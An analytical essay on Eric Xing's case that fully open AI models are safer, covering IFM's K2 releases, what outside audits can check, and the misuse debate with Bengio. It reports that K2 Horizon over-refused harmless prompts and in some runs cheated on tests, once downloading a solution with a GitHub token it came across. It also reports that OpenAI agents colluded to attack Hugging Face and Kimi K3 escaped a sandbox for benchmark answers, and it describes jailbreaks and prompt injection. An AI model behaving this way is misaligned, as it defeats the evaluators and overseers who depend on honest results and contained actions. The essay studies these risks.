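# Eric Xing's argument that openness and transparency make AI safer

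## Who Eric Xing is and what he argues

Eric Xing is a computer scientist who argues that artificial intelligence is safer when people outside the companies that build it can study how it works and how its makers trained it. He is president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In May 2025 he founded MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), a laboratory that publishes its models together with their data and code, so he has a stake in the question. Goldman (2025) reported in *What Eric Xing’s Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase* that he sees MBZUAI as part of the United Arab Emirates' effort to build "soft power" through open research. According to the World Economic Forum's biography of him, one of his two doctorates is in molecular biology,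 and he often compares the dangers of AI with those of viruses and gene editing.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Developers differ in how much of a model they share.

- A **closed model** is one that people can use only through its maker's service. The maker keeps the weights, the data and the methods private. OpenAI's GPT models, which run ChatGPT, are the usual example.
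- An **open-weight model** is one whose weights anyone can download, though its developer discloses little about the training data and methods. Meta's Llama is an example.
- A **fully open model** comes with its weights, its training data or the recipe for it, the code, the training logs and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. IFM's K2 Horizon, a group of six models from September 2026, is an example.

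Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) made the same distinction, placing OpenAI and Anthropic at the closed end and some Chinese developers in the middle. Xing does not think the middle position is enough. tbreak quoted him as saying, "Open source is much more than open weights." He has explained that someone who has only the weights can use and modify a model but must wait for the developer's next version, because only the developer can rebuild the model from scratch.

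An open-weight release carries most of the risk that critics worry about but only part of the benefit that Xing promises. Misusing a model takes little more than the weights, but a researcher who wants to know why the model behaves as it does may need everything else that a fully open release includes.

### His public statements, 2021 to 2026

Xing worried about AI that nobody understands before he argued publicly for openness as a safety measure. In Wired Middle East's interview *The head of Abu Dhabi’s AI university* (July 25, 2021), he complained about "monster models". The largest language models had by then grown from billions of parameters (roughly, their weights) to more than a trillion, and he said it was very hard to predict what such a model had learned or to know whether to believe it. Engineers can usually trace the cause of an aircraft crash because they know the physics of every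 part. He said AI researchers had no such habit of tracking errors and found the work tedious and unrewarding. He imagined a model at a power plant giving absurd recommendations that no one recognized as absurd until there was an accident.

The remedy he proposed in 2021 was a theory, a small set of principles that would unify machine learning in the way the Standard Model unifies most of the forces of physics. He did not mention releasing models. The ignorance he complained of included the makers' own, so if OpenAI published every file it holds, outsiders would know as much about a model as OpenAI does, and that might still be too little. Openness, which he argued for later, helps with this problem only if having more researchers work on it leads to faster progress.

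Xing argued against alarm about AI in *Ignore the doomerists*, an essay published in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, on November 10, 2023. The World Economic Forum published a version two days later as *The RenAIssance* (2023). The British government had just held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Xing thought that talk of human extinction was panicking governments. He said little about openness in the essay, mainly claiming that new regulation would protect large technology companies from open-source competitors.

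His fullest statement on openness is an answer in The Deep View's podcast *Is the Path to Empowerment Paved by AI?* (September 30, 2024). The host, Ian Krietzberg, asked whether open models might help people make chemical or biological weapons. "I actually don't think secrecy is a recipe for security," Xing replied. Secrets leak eventually, he said, and when they do it is better to have many people who know the technology and can contain the damage. He compared AI models to cars, saying he feels safer in a Mercedes because any garage can repair it, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how a GPT model was made. Openness also exposes a technology to scrutiny, which in his view makes it easier to regulate.

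On January 20, 2026, he defended the position in Davos, on a World Economic Forum panel with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. dig.watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) is a machine-made transcript of the session, garbled in places (it has "MPCI" for MBZUAI). MBZUAI's *Eric Xing explores the ‘next phase of intelligence’ at Davos* (2026) has cleaner wording for several of his remarks. Xing told the panel that open source was something close to a responsibility and the natural way to do science, not a goal in itself. He also asked whether people would feel safer with only one carmaker in the world, or whether 10 or 100 would be better. MBZUAI's account omits this question, and the transcript garbles its second half.

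K2 Horizon followed on September 3, 2026. Xing told Reuters that he wanted it to be a reference point for what "a truly open model release" can look like, and to show policymakers that an open model can also be competitive. In a statement MBZUAI (2026) published the same day, he said progress depends on being able to examine and improve a technology, and that access through a company's interface is not enough. The largest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion parameters, although in 2021 Xing had asked Wired Middle East whether anyone really needed a model with 100 billion.

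### How dangerous he thinks AI is

Whether a model should be published depends on what malicious people could do with it, or what it could do by itself. If it could help someone kill millions of people, being able to study it would not justify publishing it. Xing is confident in openness largely because he believes present systems are nowhere near that dangerous.

He made the case at length in *The RenAIssance*. People who predict catastrophe, he wrote, extend a few years of rapid growth indefinitely, although physical laws, energy and the limits of each design have constrained every earlier technology. He likened this to expecting a bicycle to fly eventually because pedaling harder, lighter materials and an electric motor keep making it faster. In the extinction story as he tells it, chatbots acquire encyclopedic knowledge, then become artificial general intelligence, with abilities as broad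 as a person's, and then a conscious superintelligence that can reproduce itself. The superintelligence turns on humanity, and nothing deters it. He argued that each of these jumps would need its own scientific breakthrough, and he considered the breakthroughs "likely impossible". He added that the story depends on AI surpassing human intelligence, for which no clear measure exists, and that calculators and microscopes already surpass people at particular things, yet nobody fears them.

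The bicycle analogy illustrates a bad inference, but it does not show that the forecasters are making one. Engineers have a theory of flight that explains why pedaling harder will not lift a bicycle off the ground. Nobody has a comparable theory of which abilities emerge as models improve, as Xing himself complained in 2021. Someone who thinks large models are that hard to predict can reasonably call the extinction story unproven, but calling its steps impossible is much harder to justify. Some serious worries also do not require a conscious machine. At Davos, Bengio was largely concerned with people who would use capable models as weapons.

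Xing accepts that AI carries risks but attributes most of them to its users. He told Krietzberg that disinformation and deepfakes come from people, much as shootings do, and that regulators should focus on products, distribution and use and leave the science largely alone. The danger he takes seriously in an out-of-control system is that it might keep training itself in pursuit of some enormous objective and use so much energy that it causes an environmental disaster. He therefore makes one exception for the science itself, which he was willing to call regulation: a person must always be able to switch a system off.

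He also argues that AI output stays inside a computer until somebody acts on it, whereas a virologist who breaks a flask may release something that spreads on its own. Materials, laboratories, laws and other people stand between the output and any physical harm. Xing calls these "checkpoints", but AI developers already use that word for saved copies of a model, so "outside barriers" is less confusing. At Davos he gave the example of the nuclear bomb, which people cannot build even though the idea is public, because they cannot get the materials or the laboratory.

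Also at Davos, he called AI systems "very vulnerable" and said that removing one machine can crash a whole cluster. He considered AI as a whole still primitive. He ranked intelligence in four levels: the book knowledge of today's language models, then the physical intelligence needed to cope with a snowed-over mountain path, then the social intelligence to divide up work with others, and last a "philosophical" intelligence that is curious without prompting. He thought signs of identity and agency would appear only at that last level, which he considered very far off.

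Fragility is less reassuring than Xing suggests. A cluster that crashes easily is a nuisance for its operator, but we can infer little from that about what a stranger could do with a downloaded copy of a finished model. In the power-plant accident he imagined in 2021, the danger came entirely from the model's unreliability.

Xing's estimates of AI's abilities have also been only partly accurate. In the 2024 podcast he expected a language model to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon, and in July 2025 Goldman reported gold-medal scores by models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But he also said in the podcast that GPT models could not do well at planning a trip and booking the flights, let alone at tasks of a hundred steps. Two years later his own institute was releasing models for that kind of work. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) lists deep research, software engineering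 and office automation among their uses. If openness is safe because models are weak, the case for it has to be made again as they grow stronger.

### The argument in five premises

Xing has made his argument mostly in conversation, so readers have to assemble it from remarks spread over several years. It has five premises.

1. **Outsiders who can study a model understand its risks better.** Xing states this outright. At Davos he said universities should build models so that the public can study how they work and "understand the safety and risk issues".
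2. **Closing a model does not stop its misuse.** He states this outright too, both at Davos and in the podcast, where he said that bad actors would find what they need elsewhere.
3. **Outside barriers stand between software and physical harm.** He says so in the 2023 essay and again at Davos. That the barriers are strong enough to make the release of any model acceptable, including much more capable ones, is a reconstruction. His reply to Bengio needs something like it, but he did not put it in those terms.
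4. **Closed control concentrates power.** This one is partly reconstructed. Xing says that no single company should monopolize an important technology, and cites the American government's breakup of Rockefeller's oil business. But he calls this a commercial argument, about price, quality and competition. The further claim that concentrated control of AI is itself a safety risk fits his carmaker question, though he has not spelled it out.
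5. **The technology is not itself evil.** He states this outright and describes it as an assumption. Harm, on this view, comes from people who use the technology wrongly.

He concludes from these claims that the benefits of openness outweigh its costs. The benefit is better understanding, and the claims about misuse and outside barriers are meant to show that the costs are small. The point about monopoly is a separate reason for openness, which would hold even if openness made AI neither safer nor more dangerous.

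Xing's conclusion also depends on the claim that published knowledge helps people who contain harm more than people who cause it, which he asserts without arguing for at any length. When more people understand a model, more can repair it, but more can also abuse it. He seems to expect a net benefit because determined abusers will get the technology anyway, so openness mainly adds defenders. That is plausible if the abusers are a well-funded team of experts, but less obvious if they could never have built or stolen a model and now only have to download one.

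### Understanding first, or acting first

This argument is in tension with Xing's 2023 essay, *The RenAIssance*. The case for openness treats understanding as what makes a technology safe, and Xing told Krietzberg that he feels less comfortable using something he knows nothing about. Yet the essay ends by praising an age that gives up "an insistence on understanding everything prior to acting". In it, he calls AI a "not fully grasped tool" and asks for the freedom to take it and use it. In 2021, he had objected to researchers who built bigger models before they understood the smaller ones.

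The two positions can be reconciled, although Xing has not done so explicitly. Perhaps understanding comes from use, and openness matters because it lets thousands of people explore at once and compare what they find. Some of his remarks support this reading. He told Krietzberg that lawmakers should gather data and observe carefully before they write strict rules, and at Davos he said people become safe and comfortable with AI by using more of it and adapting quickly.

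Trial and error works well when mistakes are small or reversible. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can restrict the service the same day, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

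## What outsiders can check in a fully open model

Xing's first premise is that people who can study a model understand its risks better. How much they can learn depends on which parts they have and whether they can afford to use them.

### What each part is good for

With the weights, outsiders can test how a model behaves. They can ask it as many questions as they like, including ones that a commercial service would block, and they know that nobody has changed the model between tests. They can also measure what happens inside it while it answers. Outsiders can do all of this with an open-weight model too, so these checks are not a reason to release the other parts of a fully open model.

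Training data help explain a model's behavior. If a model gives accurate instructions for making a poison, a researcher can search the data for such instructions. If the search finds them, the developer can remove them before training the next model. Otherwise, the model has pieced the answer together from less harmful material, and filtering will be harder. Researchers can also check whether the data included questions from a safety test, in which case a good score on that test means little. In *K2-V2* (2025), its paper on the 70-billion-parameter model of the same name, IFM's K2 Team argued that a model's weaknesses are hard to trace to their origins without the training data.

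Intermediate checkpoints show when a behavior appeared. The team asked successive versions of K2-V2 to explain quantum entanglement to a five-year-old, a high school student and a graduate student. A version from late in training did this well. The version from the next stage, after intensive training in mathematics, went back and forth about teddy bears and socks without producing an answer. A researcher with only the later version would see the failure but could not know that the model had recently been able to do the task.

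Code lets others repeat the training and tests with the same settings, and logs record what went wrong. While training the largest K2 Horizon model, IFM went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, usually after a sudden jump in the model's error. Logs like these could show whether a developer noticed a problem and what it did next. IFM also trained four of the six K2 Horizon models on the same 22 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so researchers can compare them to check whether a behavior depends on a model's size.

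### Tracing a behavior to its data

Xing's team traced one behavior of the 375-billion-parameter model this way, using Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in which an AI agent types commands into a live computer session. Some commands take a while, and the screen does not change until they finish. Early versions of the model often responded by repeatedly trying to interrupt or kill the command. The team counted an attempt at a task as stuck if the model did this for at least five turns in a row.

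At the end of mid-training, a stage that follows the main training and uses more carefully chosen data, 12.9% of attempts got stuck. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, only reduced this to 11.6%. The rate fell below 1% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, because the model had learned to wait. The team then checked the data and found that in the fine-tuning examples from this kind of session, the agent waited in 70.1% of the turns where the screen had not changed. In the comparable data from the end of mid-training, the agent waited in none of the 446 such turns.

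Getting stuck is a nuisance rather than a danger, but a researcher could look for the origin of deceptive behavior in the same way. The match between examples and behavior is only a correlation. To confirm that the examples cause the behavior, someone would have to go back to the model as it was before fine-tuning and fine-tune it again without the examples of waiting. Outsiders can do that only if they have the intermediate checkpoint, the code and the data.

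The team also found a more worrying behavior when it had another AI model review 500 attempts in which the 375-billion-parameter model had passed a Terminal-Bench task. The reviewer judged that 24 of them (4.8%) involved cheating. In one, the agent accidentally destroyed the data it was supposed to recover, then found an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and downloaded the task's published solution from there. The team audited only the finished model and did not trace the origin of the cheating. Anyone with enough computing power can now repeat the audit on the intermediate checkpoints to see whether the cheating began with reinforcement learning or earlier.

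In both cases IFM was studying its own model, so the results show that the method works but not that outsiders will use it. Some developers are building on the release. *Jais 3* (2026) shows a practical benefit of openness, though it is not safety research. It describes a family of Arabic-language models that start from K2 Horizon and reuse some of its training data, which raised average scores in Arabic by 9 to 35 points.

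### IFM's safety tests

IFM tested K2-V2 on 14,700 prompts from 72 data sets and got the desired response to 86.41% of them. The model was supposed to refuse requests for harmful help, whether they were made directly or with a jailbreak, a trick meant to get around its safety training. Other prompts only looked dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python program, and the model was supposed to answer those.

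More than 97% of its responses about chemistry and biology were safe. But it scored only 0.11 on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which means it failed to properly answer almost nine in ten. A model that refuses this readily will do well on tests where refusing is the right answer, so the high safety scores are less impressive than they look. They also don't measure whether the model could have helped with harmful requests, which matters because anyone who holds the weights can remove its refusal training.

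K2-V2 was also weak against jailbreaks, which made up more than half of the data sets on which it scored below 0.8. Its reasoning, which users can read, sometimes diverged from its answer. In a test where it had to guard a password, it sometimes wrote the password in its reasoning while giving a correct final answer. IFM had already had similar trouble with K2 Think, a reasoning model it released in September 2025. Soon after the release, there were reports that the model's visible reasoning had helped people get past its safeguards.

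These are the developer's own tests, and openness lets others repeat them. Resistance to jailbreaks had looked like K2-V2's main weakness, but when Xing's team tested the model again in 2026 with a different selection of tasks, it scored 0.967, better than the 0.918 of its successor, K2 Horizon. The change may come from the choice of tasks or from the grading. Anyone can download K2-V2 and find out, whereas with a closed model they would depend on the company to explain the difference. However, they may not be able to repeat the second test exactly, because IFM graded the answers with GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed model that OpenAI could withdraw.

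K2 Horizon's results were good in conversation but poor when it worked as an agent. As a chatbot, the largest model scored 0.976 on refusing plainly harmful requests. The team also gave it 254 malicious tasks in sealed-off test environments where it could browse, write code and handle files. It made usable progress toward the harmful goal in 41.7% of these tasks. The worst results came from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads while doing something harmless. In 40 such tasks, the model fully refused only once and gave the attacker usable help 25 times. The team concluded that its results do not support letting any of the six models work unattended.

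IFM could have published this frank and useful warning without releasing the weights. The team also did not test whether K2 Horizon could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the risk Krietzberg had raised with Xing in 2024.

### What IFM promised and what it published

At the launch on September 3, 2026, MBZUAI announced that every K2 Horizon model was "released fully open", with its weights, code, training data and methodology. Xing told Reuters that the release also included intermediate checkpoints, so that researchers could retrace the models' development and reproduce the results.

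This was not yet true of every model in the group. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the download page for the largest model, said that the final version had been released and that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released". IFM's *K2-Horizon-32B-GGUF* explained that only an unfinished version of the 32-billion-parameter model was available. IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF* described the 7-billion-parameter model's data, code and intermediate checkpoints as already public, as the announcement had said.

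By November IFM had largely caught up. Xing's team now lists 380 checkpoints for the six models, 68 of them for the largest, along with 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 collections of code. The main gap is in the later stages of training, for which IFM has published the programs that produce the data but generally not the data themselves. tbreak had reported at launch that IFM was offering "data-construction recipes or training data", which allowed for recipes without the data.

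These later stages are usually where developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and where K2 Horizon learned most of its habits as an agent. IFM's programs use other companies' AI models to write many of the examples, and those models rarely write the same thing twice, so an outsider who runs the programs will get similar examples but not the ones K2 Horizon learned from. Similar examples are enough to study how the method works in general, but may not be enough to find the particular examples behind a harmful habit. Some of the original data may still be obtainable, since *Jais 3* reports that its developers reused K2 Horizon's own mid-training data.

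### Whether the lessons apply to stronger models

Xing wanted K2 Horizon to show that an open model can be competitive. In his team's published results, the largest K2 Horizon model keeps up with some closed models on office tasks but falls well behind on difficult science.

| Test (score in %) | K2 Horizon 375B | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking (using tools for banking tasks) | 34.0 | 31.1 | 28.7 | 37.3 |
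| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working in a live computer session) | 70.2 | 80.9 | 75.7 | 80.5 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 16.9 |

The comparison leaves out the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the real gap is wider. The gap may matter less for safety problems that come from how developers train models rather than from how capable the models are. For example, K2 Horizon's wrongful refusals and poor resistance to certain jailbreaks were about equally bad in all six sizes, which led the team to blame its training recipe. If closed companies use similar recipes, their models may have similar faults, and a fix found on K2 Horizon might work for them too. Outsiders cannot easily tell how similar the recipes are, because the companies keep them secret.

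Other dangers appear only once a model is capable enough, and a weak model can look safe because it is incompetent. In one group of malicious web tasks, the smallest K2 Horizon model avoided giving usable help 90% of the time, and the largest only 65%. The team suspects that the small model often failed to operate the websites. The 32-billion-parameter model did about as well as the largest on malicious tasks overall, but it completed only 66.7% of the harmless ones, while the largest completed 86.0%. Someone who studied only the smaller models would underestimate what a stronger one might do for an attacker, and the strongest closed models may have dangerous abilities that no fully open model yet has.

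### The cost of repeating the training

The most thorough check on a developer's account is to train the model again. We can estimate what that would cost for K2-V2. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token: roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. K2-V2 has 70 billion parameters, and its main training run used 12.25 trillion tokens:

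6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (12.25 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁴ operations

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The run would take about 3.6 million chip-hours and cost roughly $7 million. A laboratory with 1,000 such chips would need about five months. These estimates leave out the later stages of training, failed attempts and salaries. Few universities would spend that much to check someone else's work, so although Xing promises that researchers can reproduce the results, in practice only a few rich institutions could.

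Repeating part of the training is much cheaper. On the same assumptions, redoing the last fine-tuning stage of the 7-billion-parameter K2 Horizon model, which used 250 billion tokens, would take about 7,300 chip-hours and cost about 15,000 dollars, plus the cost of producing the examples again. Many university groups could afford that, and such an experiment could show whether a particular set of examples causes a behavior. Testing an existing model costs even less. Even the largest K2 Horizon model runs on one server with eight chips, which would cost about 16 dollars an hour at the same price per chip-hour.

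### Private access for evaluators

A company can also let outsiders examine a model without publishing it. METR, an organization that independently evaluates AI systems, had this kind of access to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help competitors move faster. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. But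 they cannot check whether that evidence supports the conclusions, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Under this arrangement, METR read a private version of Anthropic's risk report and a large amount of other internal data, and it still disagreed with the company in part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

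Private access lets evaluators study the strongest models and answer questions about a company's conduct that no release of weights and data would settle. Xing's argument overlooks this advantage. Claude's weights, for instance, don't show how much Anthropic's researchers rely on AI. Private access also avoids giving the weights to people who would misuse them. But the company decides who gets in and what they may publish, and everyone else has to trust the evaluator. With K2 Horizon, a researcher who doubts IFM's safety results can rerun the tests without asking permission.

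## Xing's answers to the misuse of open models

Researchers who want to check IFM's safety results can download K2 Horizon, but so can criminals who want to use it to attack people. Xing gave his fullest answer to this problem at Davos in January 2026, in a discussion with Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and professor at the University of Montreal.

### Bengio's case

Bengio does not oppose open models in general. According to dig.watch's transcript, he said he had long promoted open source and open science as a professor. He thinks today's open models do more good than harm, because they help safety research and make AI more democratic.

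Bengio's objection concerns more capable models. Biologists are working out how to design DNA sequences for viruses that have never existed. Bengio said that someone who found the sequence of a virus that could kill half the planet obviously should not publish it. He expects that AI, if it keeps improving, will eventually be able to generate such sequences. He thinks some people would use it that way because they are unstable or want to destroy an enemy, so at that stage "we should not just give it to everyone". He would limit the number of such systems and put them under shared control.

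Bengio and Xing therefore agree about present models. They disagree about whether a model could ever be too dangerous to release.

### Misuse of closed models

Xing argued that harm comes from people who misuse a technology, and that closing a model does not stop them. Bengio had already conceded part of this when he said that companies' monitors and guardrails still don't work well enough.

But a safeguard can fail often and still be worth having. The company behind a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, screen what people ask, and close the accounts of those who keep trying to misuse it. These measures won't stop everyone, but some people will give up. To show that openness does little harm, Xing needs the stronger claim that keeping a model closed does not reduce misuse much. His only support for that claim is his remark in the 2024 podcast that bad actors would find what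 they need elsewhere.

### Outside barriers

Xing also argued that outside barriers limit misuse, such as the controls on materials and laboratories that keep people from building a nuclear bomb. Bengio replied that people can carry out the physical steps for an AI, and that robots eventually will. Xing answered that people face outside barriers too, but added that a virus does not face them.

Xing meant that AI is easier to contain than a virus. But Bengio was worried about an AI that helps someone make a virus, and by Xing's own account little would stop the virus once it got out. The outside barriers would have to stop every attempt before a virus got out.

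The comparison with a nuclear bomb also favors Xing's argument, because producing the material for a bomb takes an industrial plant that few countries have, whereas many universities and companies own equipment for working with viruses. In biology, much of the protection comes from how few people have the necessary skill. A capable model could supply some of that skill, weakening one of the barriers that Xing relies on to contain the model.

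### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 1,000 people want to use a certain model to cause physical harm. If the model is closed, the company's safeguards block 900 of them. If it is open, nothing blocks them. Outside barriers then stop 99% of those who got the model's help. One person succeeds with the closed model and ten succeed with the open one. Xing is right that closing the model did not stop misuse, but it did prevent nine attacks out of ten:

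attacks prevented = people whom closing the model really stops × share who would get past the outside barriers = 900 × 0.01 = 9

Suppose that an equally capable model is already public, and that 800 of the 900 people use that one instead. Closing the first model then stops only 100 people and prevents one attack. A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools, and here it is small.

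Cyberattacks need no special materials or laboratory, but defenders can still fix software and monitor their networks. Suppose these defenses stop half of the attackers.

| Invented case | Successful attacks if the model is closed | Successful attacks if it is open | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm, no equivalent model public | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Physical harm, equivalent model public | 9 | 10 | 1 |
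| Cyberattack, no equivalent model public | 50 | 500 | 450 |
| Cyberattack, equivalent model public | 450 | 500 | 50 |

The rows show the number of attacks but not the damage they do, and a single engineered pandemic could be worse than hundreds of break-ins. The example also assumes that the model's abilities don't affect how many people get past the barriers. If the model's help let 5% of people past the physical barriers instead of 1%, the difference in the first row would rise from 9 attacks to 45.

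### Marginal risk in practice

Xing's claim that bad actors would look elsewhere is most convincing when open models are nearly as good as closed ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the UK AI Security Institute had put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. On these figures, keeping a leading model closed delays misuse by several months. Defenders can use that time to fix weaknesses if they have access to the model.

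The institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the Chinese company Moonshot published the model's weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, K3 reached step 17, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at such tasks, and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access, though their simulated network had no active defenders.

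Releasing K3 therefore added something to what attackers could already download, but much less than releasing the best closed model would have.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it estimated their marginal risk directly. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The resulting model still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models.

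If each developer judges its model only against the last open one, every release can look nearly harmless while the total danger keeps growing.

### Adaptation with casualties

Xing told the panel that people eventually grow comfortable with powerful inventions and learn to judge them better. He compared this to living with a virus. People naturally want to stop a virus, he said, but sometimes nature makes them coexist with it, and despite "some casualties" the population becomes stronger.

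This reasonably describes how people learn to cope with scams or fake videos, where each case does limited damage and others can learn from it what to look for. But it doesn't apply to Bengio's example, because a society cannot learn much from an event that kills half its members, and even a far smaller disaster would do great harm before people learned from it.

Harari doubted that adaptation would be quick. He said it took 200 years of terrible wars to learn how to build a good industrial society, "and this was just steam engines". Xing's trust in adaptation assumes that humanity will get a second chance if it chooses wrongly, and Harari wanted a mechanism that would provide one.

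### Primitive AI and the attack on Hugging Face

Xing's last answer was that current AI is too primitive to be the danger people fear. He asked the panel whether a system of "that kind of dumbness" could really become superintelligent and come after us. For example, MBZUAI quotes him as saying, "we haven't seen two LMs collaborating yet". Harari called this wonderful news and hoped it was true and would last, because otherwise "we are in very, very deep trouble". He also pointed out that the simple algorithms that choose what people see on social media had already done great damage.

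Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, was less reassured by the state of the technology. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), published at the launch of the 2026 report, he said several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

Xing's example held for about six months, until July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the site where IFM and many other developers publish their models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

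Xing had also said that models do not understand each other as people do and have no sense of self. The attack doesn't refute this, but it suggests that models can work together anyway. His own institute now trains for one form of teamwork, delegation to subagents, which his team includes in its account of K2 Horizon's training data.

The attack supports Xing in that the harm stayed inside computers and keeping OpenAI's models closed did not prevent it. But it also shows that AI can do serious harm without leaving a computer, where the outside barriers Xing relies on are weakest. Nor did any malicious person ask for the attack, which fits badly with his view that harm comes from people misusing technology, although one can blame OpenAI for failing to contain its agents.

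Open models can behave in similar ways. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

### Why nobody can undo a release

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weight files can copy them perfectly at almost no cost, and each copy works without any connection to the developer. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can delete the original files and publish a safer version, but the old copies will still work. A license can forbid harmful uses, but somebody has to find the offender before a court can enforce it. The UK AI Security Institute has warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

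This also limits the one rule that Xing would impose on AI research, that a person must always be able to switch a system off. Nobody can switch off every copy of an open model, because each person running one can switch off only their own. Bengio described a related danger in a World Economic Forum podcast, saying that if AI systems learned to copy themselves across many computers, "we could not just pull the plug".

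Refusal training offers little protection after a release. It adjusts the weights so that the model tends to decline harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, this takes little expertise or money, and Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Users do not need their own hardware, since Lambert (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, linked to companies that offer such models as an online service. K2 Horizon's high scores for refusing harmful requests therefore apply only to the model as IFM published it, and an attacker could use a modified version.

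The 2026 International AI Safety Report raised the same problems. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledged that open-weight models have large benefits, especially for people with few resources, but warned that developers cannot recall these models, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use them where nobody is monitoring.

### Removing dangerous training data

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can try to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge, because removing refusal training will not expose knowledge the model never learned.

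O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing text about dangerous biology from the training data. The models kept their other abilities and resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of further training, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, for example through a search tool. On the assumptions used earlier to price K2-V2's training, a 300-million-token attack would also take only about nine chip-hours and cost less than 20 dollars, so the result is weak evidence about what a well-funded group could do.

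Moonshot tried something similar for hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and compared the result with a version trained on the unfiltered data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the filtered version 81%, and K3 33.3%. Filtering lowered the score by about a tenth, but the rest of the new training still left it at more than twice K3's.

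Two things may explain why the effect was so small. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with a large amount of additional training, so filtering the new data could not remove what K3 had already learned. Hacking also draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Dangerous biology is probably easier to separate from what most users need.

Still, the cut may have mattered for marginal risk. Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7% of the same tasks. Kimi would have beaten that score without the filtering but fell short of it once filtered.

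Outsiders cannot check what Moonshot removed because it keeps its training data private. A fully open developer could let them search its data, which is an advantage of Xing's approach. But if the developer also published its filter, attackers would know exactly what to put back.

At Davos, Choi proposed going further by building AI that understands human norms well enough to refuse to learn harmful things. That might make filtering more thorough, but the refusal is less certain to survive a release, since someone with the weights could try to train it away.

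### Measuring the risk and setting a limit

Toward the end of the panel, Xing asked how to measure the risk and said, "I don't really know the exact answer." He asked Bengio whether developers should stop building such systems or build them while measuring the risk carefully and trying out all the scenarios. Bengio agreed that developers must measure the risk, and do so continually instead of once before release. He added, and Xing fully agreed, that society needs both technical and social safeguards because people can do a lot of harm even with safe systems.

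This agreement creates a difficulty for open releases. A developer can keep testing a model after publishing it, but if the tests reveal a danger, the developer can only warn people. It therefore has to do most of the testing before the release and decide in advance what result would make it withhold the model.

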